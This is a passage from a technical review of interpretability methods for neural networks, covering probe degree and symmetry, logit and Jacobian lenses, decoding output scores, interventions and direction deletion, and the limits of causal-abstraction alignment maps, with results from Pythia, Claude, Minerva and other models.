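Suppose two models have output matrices $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda'$ and give the same scores on every input, so that $\Lambda' h' = \Lambda h$. If the activations span the whole $d$-dimensional space and both matrices have full rank, we can pick $d$ independent rows of $\Lambda$, and the matching rows of $\Lambda'$ are also independent. Solving the equations for those rows gives $h' = Gh$, with the same invertible matrix $G$ for every input. If the output map has a bias, $h'$ may also include a constant shift.

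Any probe $f$ on the first model then has a counterpart on the second that undoes the change of coordinates and applies $f$. If the probe family doesn't contain that counterpart, the concept may seem absent from the second model. Lee and Kondor showed this with a quadratic probe that could use only 50 products of individual entries. After a change of coordinates, its predictions were worse than a constant guess.

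They also require the family to consist of all weighted sums of a finite list of functions. This leaves only polynomials, as a one-dimensional example shows. If the family contains $f(x)$, it must also contain $f(ax+b)$ for every shift $b$ and every nonzero stretch $a$.

- For $x^2$, this gives $a^2x^2 + 2abx + b^2$, so a list of $x^2$, $x$ and 1 is enough.
- For $e^x$, stretching gives $e^{2x}$, $e^{3x}$ and so on, and no finite list produces them all.
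- For a ReLU, each shift puts the kink in a new place, so no finite list is long enough here either.

The theorem covers continuous functions in any number of dimensions, but it allows only complete sets of polynomials. Rank-limited quadratic probes don't quite qualify, because the sum of two rank-1 products can have rank 2. They do meet the theorem's requirement about coordinates, because a linear change of coordinates never raises a probe's rank.

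The theorem doesn't determine which degree to choose. The proof applies at the last layer, where the output map is linear, so a matched probe has degree 1. In earlier layers, two models that behave identically need not be related by a linear map and a shift. One might store $a$ and $b$, and the other $a$ and $ab$. Each pair determines the other, so suitable later layers could produce the same outputs from both. A linear probe for whether $a$ equals $b$ would fail on the first model and succeed on the second, while a quadratic probe would succeed on both. If the probe family had to allow for every change of this kind, no fixed degree would be enough, because substituting a product into a polynomial can raise its degree. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have richer or only approximate symmetries.

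A probe's training can depend on the choice of coordinates even when the set of functions its family can express does not. Lee and Kondor retrained several probes on data from Pythia-70M after each of 20 random changes of coordinates. A rank-1 product had an average AUC of 0.985, which hardly varied. An MLP with a similar number of weights averaged 0.848, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across coordinate systems. An MLP's first layer can undo any such change, so this variation came from training.

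### How low-degree probes performed

Lee and Kondor tested whether probes could predict if $a$ and $b$, stored in 64 dimensions, were equal. Their linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501, and their full quadratic probe had 1.000. They extended this test by placing $2N$ points evenly around a circle with alternating labels. The case $N = 2$ is the equality test. For every $N$ from 2 to 8, a probe of degree $N-1$ performed at chance, while one of degree $N$ reached 98.5% to 99.5% accuracy on new points.

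A probe of degree $N-1$ can do no better than guessing, whatever its weights. On a circle, a polynomial of that degree is a sum of waves with at most $N-1$ cycles. Adding up the values of such a wave at the $2N$ points with alternating signs always gives zero. The probe's margins therefore sum to zero, as they did for a linear probe on the equality.

In a separate test, Lee and Kondor used sentences stating whether each of three propositions was true. They trained linear probes to read the three truth values from two Pythia models, then trained polynomials on the probes' scores to predict whether an odd number of the propositions were true. Degree-1 polynomials did no better than chance, degree-2 polynomials reached an AUROC of at most 0.68, and degree-3 polynomials reached at least 0.999 at every layer they tested.

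Their most realistic test was subject–verb agreement, which depends on whether two tokens match in number. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties and applied them to a subject and a verb, which gave 60 scores per pair. Three classifiers then used these scores to predict agreement, with the following AUROCs:

| Model | Linear | One product | All products | All products, on training pairs |
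|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.901 | 0.819 | 0.995 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.930 | 0.855 | 1.000 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.955 | 0.872 | 1.000 |

The classifier with all 1,830 products could have computed the same function as the one with a single product, but it scored about 0.08 lower on new pairs because it overfitted its 4,000 training pairs. With so few labels, a researcher would learn more from the failure of a single-product classifier than from the failure of the larger one.

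The subjects and verbs came from different sentences, so no attention head had compared them. The result shows that Pythia stores number in a form that a single product can compare, and one attention head can compute dozens of such products, but it doesn't show that a head makes this comparison. The researchers also used labels to choose the subspace that the 60 scores represent. If none of the 30 probes had tracked number, the product would have failed even if the activations contained number.

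For Pythia-410M, a classifier that multiplied matching entries of the two activation vectors had a balanced accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 86.3% for one that multiplied scores from the number probes. Products of matching entries depend on the choice of coordinates, so the first classifier was a poor stand-in for an attention head, which can multiply any reading of one token by any reading of the other.

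Training can fail to find the best low-rank probe because fitting one is not a convex problem. When the target was the area of a rectangle, a rank-1 probe could represent it exactly as the product of width and height. A full quadratic probe explained all of the variance, but the trained rank-1 probe explained 98.4%, so its training gap was 1.6% of the variance.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, reduce this problem by training one degree at a time. They fit a linear probe, freeze it, add squared terms $\lambda_r(u_r^\top h)^2$, freeze those, and continue with higher powers. They used these probes to detect harmful prompts in four language models. For some models and categories of harm, accuracy was up to 10% higher than with linear probes and up to 6% higher than with MLPs of the same size.

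Their probes read the average activation over all the tokens in a prompt, which could hide the product $ab$ of two values $a$ and $b$. If $a$ and $b$ are both $+1$ on half the tokens and both $-1$ on the rest, their product is $+1$ on every token, but each averages to zero.

Comparisons between degrees also need a well-trained linear baseline. After 3,000 steps, Whipp's linear copy of an early GPT-2 block explained only 25% of the variance in the block's output, whereas the exact least-squares solution explained 95%. A layer with product terms reached 95% in about 3,000 steps. A researcher who compared the two trained layers then would have credited the product terms with a gain that came from faster training.

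### What a null result at degree 2 excludes

Suppose a probe is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the activations. The best such probe does no better than guessing by label frequencies exactly when each function has the same average over the "yes" examples as over the "no" examples. If a function's two averages differed, giving it a small weight would lower the loss. When all the averages match, no small change in the weights lowers the loss, and because the loss is convex, no larger change does either. So the best linear probe gives an exact null result only when the two groups of activations have the same mean. At degree 2, they must also have the same variances and covariances.

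This excludes the equality of $a$ and $b$, which have positive covariance in one group and negative covariance in the other. It also excludes a feature like "country" in BlueDot's classifier, which depended on distance from zero along one direction.

Limiting the rank to 1 doesn't create new exact null results. If the means are equal but the covariances differ, the variance differs along at least one direction, so a single squared reading along that direction lowers the loss. But the improvement may be too small to detect if the signal is spread over many pairs of directions.

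Restricting the sign of a probe's output is more dangerous. Oldfield and colleagues' comparison probes included the form $h^\top A^\top A\,h$, which is a sum of squares and can only grow with distance from zero. In the simplified version of BlueDot's classifier, texts that mention a country lie closer to zero, so a probe of this form could learn to detect "no country" but not "country", unless it could also reverse the sign.

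A null result at degree 2 does not rule out a code that shows up only in products of three or more readings. If a label is the product of three independent values, each $+1$ or $-1$, then each value averages zero in both groups and no two are correlated. The same can happen along a single direction. Suppose it stores a whole number from 0 to 7, each equally common, and the label is "yes" for 0, 3, 5 and 6. The "yes" numbers sum to 14 and their squares sum to 70, and the same is true of the "no" numbers. No quadratic probe can extract anything, but seven ReLU units followed by a linear readout can give the correct answer every time.

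Adding weights doesn't make up for a degree that is too low, as the table shows for activations 1,024 numbers long:

| Probe | Weights | Can express $ab$ | Can express $abc$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,025 | No | No |
| Rank-1 quadratic | 3,076 | Yes | No |
| MLP, four ReLU units | 4,105 | Yes | Yes |
| Full quadratic | 525,825 | Yes | No |

A quadratic probe captures only part of what an attention head computes. The score for a pair of tokens has degree 2 in the activations, but the softmax then takes its exponential, $e^s = 1 + s + s^2/2 + \dots$, and $s^2$ already has degree 4. So the average score can be the same in both groups while the average attention weight differs.

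A few products capture little of what a trained MLP block computes beyond a linear map. Whipp fitted the best linear map to each of 36 blocks in three small language models, then added a quadratic term of rank 16. The linear maps alone explained between 22% and 99.6% of the variance. The quadratic term usually added less than one percentage point and never more than 13. This held even for a model with gated blocks, which compute products themselves. Each of those blocks adds up thousands of gated products, so the failure may be due to the low rank as much as the low degree. Balogh's polynomials of up to degree 7 also fitted GPT-2's blocks poorly, which suggests that degree matters too.

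Both studies tried to reproduce a block's whole output, but a probe needs to find only one concept in it. There is little evidence about what degree a probe needs to detect natural concepts. Lee and Kondor tested combinations of three grammatical properties, such as being a noun, singular and a subject, and found that degree 3 improved the AUROC by at most 0.001 over degree 2. But a linear rule can already detect when all three properties are present by checking whether the sum of their scores passes a threshold, so higher degrees could add little.

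## Whether the trained model reads what its architecture could read

A matched probe's success shows that a model's later layers could extract a concept with suitable weights, but their trained weights may not do so. To find out what the trained model does, researchers either read the activations with the model's own weights or change the activations and see how the output changes.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

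The complete native readout of a set of activations is the model's output, since the later layers compute it from them. But the output only ranks possible next tokens, and researchers often want to know about a concept that the model is not about to mention. They therefore use lenses, which replace the later layers with something simpler and keep the model's own output map. (The test of BERT's frozen heads was a native readout too, though it used attention weights.)

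The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It skips the later layers altogether:

$$\text{logit lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the output map and $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's final normalisation. *U-Space* (2026) points out that this treats the skipped layers as if they left the activations unchanged. The approximation is fair near the end of the network, where few layers remain, but poor near the beginning.

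Researchers at Anthropic corrected for the skipped layers in Gurnee and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens starts from a small change to the activation of token $t$ at layer $\ell$. This change moves the final activations of that token and of every later token $t'$, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the rate at which each number moves. The researchers average this matrix over tokens and over 1,000 prompts, then put the result in place of the later layers:

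$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{Jacobian lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The output is a ranked list of the tokens that such an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens, and neither lens needs labels.

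The Jacobian lens's ranked list of tokens can contain steps that the model never writes down. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49 to the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". At the last token, 21 reached the top of the list first, 42 followed about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. The tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's output, tends to skip such steps and show the final answer early.

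The Jacobian lens works only in part of the network, from about 38% to 92% of the depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the readouts as noisy before this range and as collapsing towards the model's output after it. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers hold nothing that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails there. The method's success may also depend on the model, since the LessWrong post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt to reproduce it on that small, older model.

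Apart from the normalisation, both lenses are linear maps. Neither can detect whether $a$ equals $b$ from activations that store the two values separately, even if the next MLP block computes $|a+b|$. Raising $a$ increases $|a+b|$ when both values are $+1$ and decreases it when both are $-1$, so the two effects cancel in the Jacobian lens's average. A lens also has fixed weights, so it can miss concepts that a trained linear probe would find.

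Gurnee and colleagues found a clear case of a lens missing information that the model was using. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages with line breaks at a regular width and had it continue them. The model broke its own lines at about the right place, which requires some record of line length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked for the length of a line instead, the model answered 46, and numbers did appear in the lens. The researchers then altered the activations to change every count in the forties to one in the sixties. The answer changed to 65, but the model still broke its lines in the same places. The researchers found the same pattern in eleven passages.

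Training can change what a native readout extracts while leaving the probe's result almost the same. *From Representation to Readout* used linear probes and the logit lens to predict the next token as Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, processed correct solutions to maths problems. Further training by reinforcement learning reduced what the logit lens extracted by up to 0.83 nats (1.2 bits) per token, but the linear probes' result never changed by more than 0.10 nats.

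The difference between the two scores at a single layer is harder to interpret. In the early layers, the logit lens did worse than a guess based on token frequencies, at least partly because the activations were not yet in the coordinates the output map uses. The paper calls the logit lens score "used information", but the score only measures what the output map would extract if it were applied directly to that layer's activations.

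### A lens and a probe on the same errors

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared both lenses with a linear probe on Minerva-7B-Instruct, an open language model trained mainly on Italian and English. They presented the model with a falsehood about each of 25 facts in five ways. The model went along with the falsehood most often, for 18 of the 25 facts, when a question about something else presupposed it.

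They then examined 29 errors to see whether the activations still encoded the truth. A lens passed if it ranked the true answer among its top ten tokens within layers 19 to 29. The probe, trained on 640 other prompts to tell false premises from true ones, passed if it flagged the premise as false.

| Readout | Layers | Found the truth | False alarms on true premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 19–29 | 25 of 29 | Not measured |
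| Logit lens | 19–29 | 21 of 29 | Not measured |
| Linear probe | 28, chosen from the same range | 14 of 29 | 5 of 20 |
| Linear probe | 10, its best layer | 18 of 29 | 4 of 20 |

The Jacobian lens did significantly better than the probe in the same range of layers (p = 0.013). Its leads over the probe's best layer (p = 0.118) and over the logit lens (p = 0.125) could be due to chance.

The lens did better than the linear probe, but the two were tested on different questions. The researchers supplied the true answer and looked for it in the lens's output, while the probe had to judge premises in general, without being given the answer to any particular question. The lens also had more chances to succeed, because the answer could appear in any of ten places on the list at each of eleven layers. On the same question, the best linear probe should do at least as well as the lens, since a lens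 computes each token's score with a linear map, apart from the normalisation.

The lenses' successes are hard to interpret without a false alarm rate. For a question about the *Mona Lisa*, the Jacobian lens listed several competing painters early in the network. A list of famous painters may well include Leonardo even if the model has not identified which of them is right.

The lens also failed for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. In five cases Minerva's vocabulary split the true answer into several tokens, so no single token represented it, and Davide and Collovà left those cases out of the 29. They conclude that a missing signal in the lens is never evidence that a concept is absent.

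### What the output scores still contain

A wrong answer seems to prove that the model failed to read whatever a probe can still find. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* explains why it doesn't. Let $Z$ be the correct answer, $R$ the activation just before the output map, $S$ the scores that the map gives to the candidate answers and $\hat Z$ the candidate with the highest score. The model computes $S$ from $R$ and picks $\hat Z$ from $S$, and neither step can add information:

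$$H(Z \mid R) \;\le\; H(Z \mid S) \;\le\; H(Z \mid \hat Z)$$

Comparing a probe's accuracy with the model's accuracy contrasts the two ends of this chain. The information may still be there in the middle.

Suppose $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, $R$ stores $Z$ exactly, and the scores for answers 0 and 1 are $0$ and $Z-2$. The second score is either $-2$ or $-1$, always below the first, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong whenever $Z$ is 1. A probe on $R$ gives the right answer in all those cases, but $Z$ can also be read from the second score. The output map preserves all the information, which is lost only when the model picks the highest score.

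The natural test is to train one decoder on $R$ and another on $S$ and compare their losses. The paper did this for two training checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, using its prompts about names and words, with six pairs per prompt. The table covers only the trials the model got wrong. A positive advantage would suggest that the activation contains information that is lost in the scores.

| Training step | Errors | Advantage of decoding the activation (nats) | 95% interval |
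|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 232 | −1.811 | −2.053 to −1.564 |
| 143,000 | 193 | −0.007 | −0.179 to 0.162 |

At the late checkpoint, the test showed no sign that the output map loses information. Across all 250 test trials, including those the model got right, the advantage was 0.096 nats, and its interval also includes zero.

The early result is a reason not to rely on the late one. The scores are linear functions of the activation, so a linear decoder of the activation could have reproduced any linear decoder of the scores. The activation decoder's advantage of −1.811 nats over nearly all the trials must therefore come from how the decoders were trained. They had only 20 training examples per answer, and the activation has 2,048 numbers, compared with 25 candidate scores. Poor training on so few examples could also have hidden a real advantage for the activation decoder at the late checkpoint.

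The same caution applies to *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. Its final-layer probe found correct answers in cases where the model answered wrongly, but a decoder of the output scores might have recovered many of those answers too.

### Why many researchers ask for interventions

Native readouts use the model's weights, but an experimenter still attaches them, so many researchers accept only interventions as evidence that a model uses information. One principle in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is that a researcher who finds information in one place should remove or change it there and check that later computations change as expected. The paper compares this to human vision, where experimenters can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise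 the object.

The three common kinds of intervention are ablation, which removes something from the activations, steering, which adds a chosen direction, and patching, which copies in activations from a run on another input. All three can mislead. After researchers ablate an attention head, later components sometimes compensate, so a small effect doesn't prove that the head had no role. Hu and colleagues compare this with zebra finches, whose song breaks down immediately when experimenters silence a certain brain region but recovers after permanent damage to it.

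*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* steered Pythia-1.4B towards the correct answer by adding a direction taken from a probe's weights. At the final checkpoint, this repaired 241 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a random direction of the same length. The later layers therefore respond to the probe's direction, but the unmodified model may not rely on it.

Interventions can also show which part of a probe's direction affects the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for unspoken intermediate steps, such as "China" in a question that requires working out the country first. They split each probe's direction into a part made of Jacobian lens directions, which typically accounted for 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. In 90 prompts, they swapped one intermediate for another along each part separately. The answer changed to match the swap in 61%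 of cases for the lens part and 28% for the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when they prevented the remainder from affecting the lens directions in later layers. A probe can therefore succeed mostly by reading directions that have little effect on the answer.

Whether a model uses information also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in both tasks. An experimenter who tried only the second task would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use this information.

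### Readable but unused: a partner's expertise

A matched probe may find a concept that the trained model ignores. The probe then overestimates what the model uses, but this doesn't lead to a false claim of absence, because a researcher claims absence only after a null result. The probe still gives a valid upper bound on what the model uses, though a loose one. However, probing alone can't show that the model ignores the concept.

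Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, describe a likely example. They had the language model Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 conversations about planning a research project. Each speaker was a high-school student, a junior researcher, an experienced researcher or a professor, and neither mentioned credentials. They then used a linear probe to predict the *other* speaker's level from the activations just before the model's next turn. The probe was most accurate at layer 8 of 80, where it reached 79% (chance was 25%), and was close to chance by layer 40.

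To see whether the model used this information, Okamoto and Sarti took pairs of conversations that differed only in one speaker's expertise. They patched activations from one conversation (the source) into the other (the target) and measured the effect at the last layer:

$$E = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{target}}}$$

where each $p$ is a probe's confidence in the source speaker's level. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing and an effect of 1 means that it carried over completely. At layer 8, where expertise was easiest to read, the effect was 0.01. It reached 0.86 at layer 36 and stayed above 0.90 from layer 40 on.

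The result at layer 8 is good evidence that the later layers did not rely on the information there. A check without a probe supports this, since patches there barely changed the model's five most probable next tokens, while patches at late layers changed about a third of them. The model may still have used the partner's expertise by reading it again from the conversation, because attention gives the later layers access to earlier tokens.

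The late layers show the opposite pattern, with a large effect where the probe finds almost nothing. This rise in the effect is weak evidence of a hidden code for expertise, because the patch adds the whole difference between the two activations, which turns the target's activation into the source's. With few layers left to alter it, the final activation will resemble the source's whether or not the model uses expertise, and at the last layer the effect has to be 1. The measurement is also doubtful because it relies on a probe for expertise at a depth where such probes do little better than chance.

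### Used but barely readable: counting objects

An absence claim is in serious doubt when a model uses information that the probe cannot find. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, report what looks like such a case. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, with one to ten shapes per image. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, each with its own token, and an extra token called CLS gathers the information for the final answer. Their model had 12 layers and gave the correct count for every test image.

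In one experiment, the researchers compared an image of two objects, A and B, with the same image with B removed. They copied the activation of A's token from the two-object run into the one-object run. If the token described only A, which is in both images, the copy should make no difference. But in the middle layers it changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy changed it from 2 to 1, so A's token must have carried some information about the rest of the image.

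Linear probes on single object tokens nevertheless gave only weak results in these layers. In the final layers, the probes decoded the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens no longer changed the answer.

Huang and Chang tried only linear probes, so they did not test whether a matched probe would have found the signal in the middle layers. A probe that copied all the later layers and received every token could have found the count, since the model counts correctly from those activations. It is harder to say whether a probe that receives a single object token could have found it.

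The patching experiment itself suggests an answer for that case. Fix all the other tokens at their values in the one-object image, and let $x$ be the activation of A's token. The model's later layers then compute

$$g(x) = \text{the model's answer when A's token is } x$$

The function $g$ takes one token and returns 2 for the token from the two-object image and 1 for the token from the one-object image. It has exactly the form of the later layers, so a matched probe given the same fixed surroundings could compute it by using the model's own weights. The best probe of this kind therefore can't fail wherever patching reliably changes the answer in line with the concept.

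The same reasoning applies to information that matters only in combination, such as the color in the question about the banana. If the experimenter fixes the fruit, the answer depends on the color alone. If patching reveals information that a probe missed, the probe family was too small, the probe was inadequately trained, or the label did not describe what the model was using.

The choice of label may well explain the probes' failure. The probes had to name the exact count, from one to ten, but patching never showed that an object token held it. In one test, the researchers copied the rectangle's token from an image of three objects into an image of the rectangle alone. The model's answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3, and a source image of four objects also raised it only to 2. The token may have carried something coarser, such as the fact that there are other objects. If so, a linear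 probe for "one object or more than one" might have done well, in which case this would not be an example of information that probes can't read.

Alternatively, each token may hold a rough estimate of the count, and the model may combine these estimates. Suppose each of nine tokens carries the true count plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Rounding the value from one token gives the right count 38% of the time, while rounding the average of all nine gives it 87% of the time. An attention head can take that average, so a probe with the same form as an attention head would recover the count much more often than a probe on one randomly chosen token.

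Poor probe training is a less likely explanation, at least for linear codes. The same training procedure produced probes with over 90% accuracy on the final layers, so it could find a strong linear signal with the available images. It could still have missed a weaker or nonlinear signal.

### Deleting a probe's direction

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting the direction a linear probe found for some information usually leaves that information in place, so the effect on performance doesn't show whether the model needs it. Many studies nevertheless conclude that the model relied on the information if performance drops, and had no use for it if performance doesn't.

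For example, suppose the activations store a label $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves $(0, y)$, so the old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. The model also fails if its later layers read the first copy, even though the information is still there. If they read the second copy, the model's output doesn't change, even though it needs the information. In both cases, the experiment tests only whether the model depends on the first copy.

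Jiang trained small sequence models on artificial tasks and refitted a probe each time after deleting a direction. When the task was to track how deeply brackets were nested, the deletion lowered the models' accuracy by nearly a third but didn't change the refitted probe's accuracy, which for a transformer was 1.000 before and after. For Mamba, a recurrent model, on a parity-tracking task, the probe's accuracy was 0.987 before and 0.988 after.

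A better test is to delete one probe's direction, fit another probe, delete its direction too, and continue until no linear probe beats chance. The experimenter then deletes all these directions in the running model and compares the damage with that from deleting the same number of random ones. In two pretrained models, deleting the full set reduced accuracy by 71% and 89%, while deleting random directions reduced it by less than 3%. The single-direction test had been badly wrong about one of these, a Mamba model on the parity task. Deleting one direction lowered its accuracy by only 0.02%, but deleting the full set removed nearly all of it.

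Davide and Collovà intervened on the 25 Minerva errors where the Jacobian lens had found the correct answer. When they deleted the lens direction for the false answer, the model answered correctly in 11 cases. Deleting the probe's direction corrected none of the errors. They take this as proof that the model can hold linearly readable information that has no causal effect on its answer.

The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion. They did not refit the probe, so the information may have survived the deletion. The probe's direction marks a premise as false, so deleting it would, if anything, make a false premise harder to detect. Deleting the lens direction for the *true* answer also restored none of the 25, but that doesn't show that the direction is unused.

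Repeated deletion removes only what linear probes can read, a limit Jiang acknowledges. If the concept is whether $a$ equals $b$, and the activations store the two values separately, the first linear probe performs at chance. The procedure therefore stops before deleting anything, and the next MLP block can still compute the answer. To show that such a block doesn't need a concept, a researcher would have to remove the concept until a newly trained probe of the block's own form could no longer find it.

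### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction, the test of whether a network's output changes as a given algorithm predicts, is a more ambitious use of interventions. Its alignment map $\phi$ is an invertible function that gives each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinates. The researcher exchanges one variable between two runs and lets the network continue from the result:

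$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{the coordinates } \phi(h_1), \text{ with one variable taken from } \phi(h_2)\big)$$

Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that solves the task. Most of the proof's other assumptions are mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are, and different inputs must give different activations in every layer. For every output, each layer must have some possible activation that produces it. The network must also have enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

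Roughly, the proof works because the map $\phi$ can carry out the algorithm itself. Since each activation identifies its input, $\phi$ can in effect recover the input, compute all the algorithm's variables from it, and write them into separate coordinates. After the exchange, $\phi^{-1}$ can map the result to an activation that produces the output the algorithm prescribes, because at least one such activation exists. The network itself may compute none of these variables. The assumption that activations identify their inputs also made mutual information useless for absence claims.

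Training found such maps in the experiments. One task was deciding whether two pairs of vectors agree in being equal or unequal, $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$. With linear maps, the two inner equalities became much harder to locate in the network's third layer, which seems to show where the network computes them. With flexible nonlinear maps, the test succeeded almost perfectly in every layer, and it still succeeded more than 80% of the time on a network with random weights.

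Pythia language models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learn to pick the right name to end a sentence, but the test still matched them to an algorithm for solving that task. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results at every step, including the earlier ones. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

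Some maps are hard to learn. On the task with two pairs of vectors, an algorithm that copies the first vector stayed at about 50% even with the flexible maps, probably because the maps were too small. The maps' failure on unfamiliar names suggests that testing maps on new kinds of input is one way to tell a real alignment from a map that has learned the task itself.

Linear maps followed the 410-million-parameter model's own progress more closely. Sutter and colleagues say this makes a linear code seem more plausible, but they can't justify the intuition formally. They advise using linear maps when there is independent reason to believe the features are linear, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity, as researchers do with probes.

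Copying whole activations, as Huang and Chang did, avoids the problem because it needs no map. But it can show only that something in the activation affects the output. To show that a particular concept affects it, a researcher has to use a map to pick out the part of the activation that holds the concept, and the limits on that map then affect the result just as the choice of probe family does. A map that is too simple may miss a concept the model uses, and one that is too flexible may supply the concept itself.
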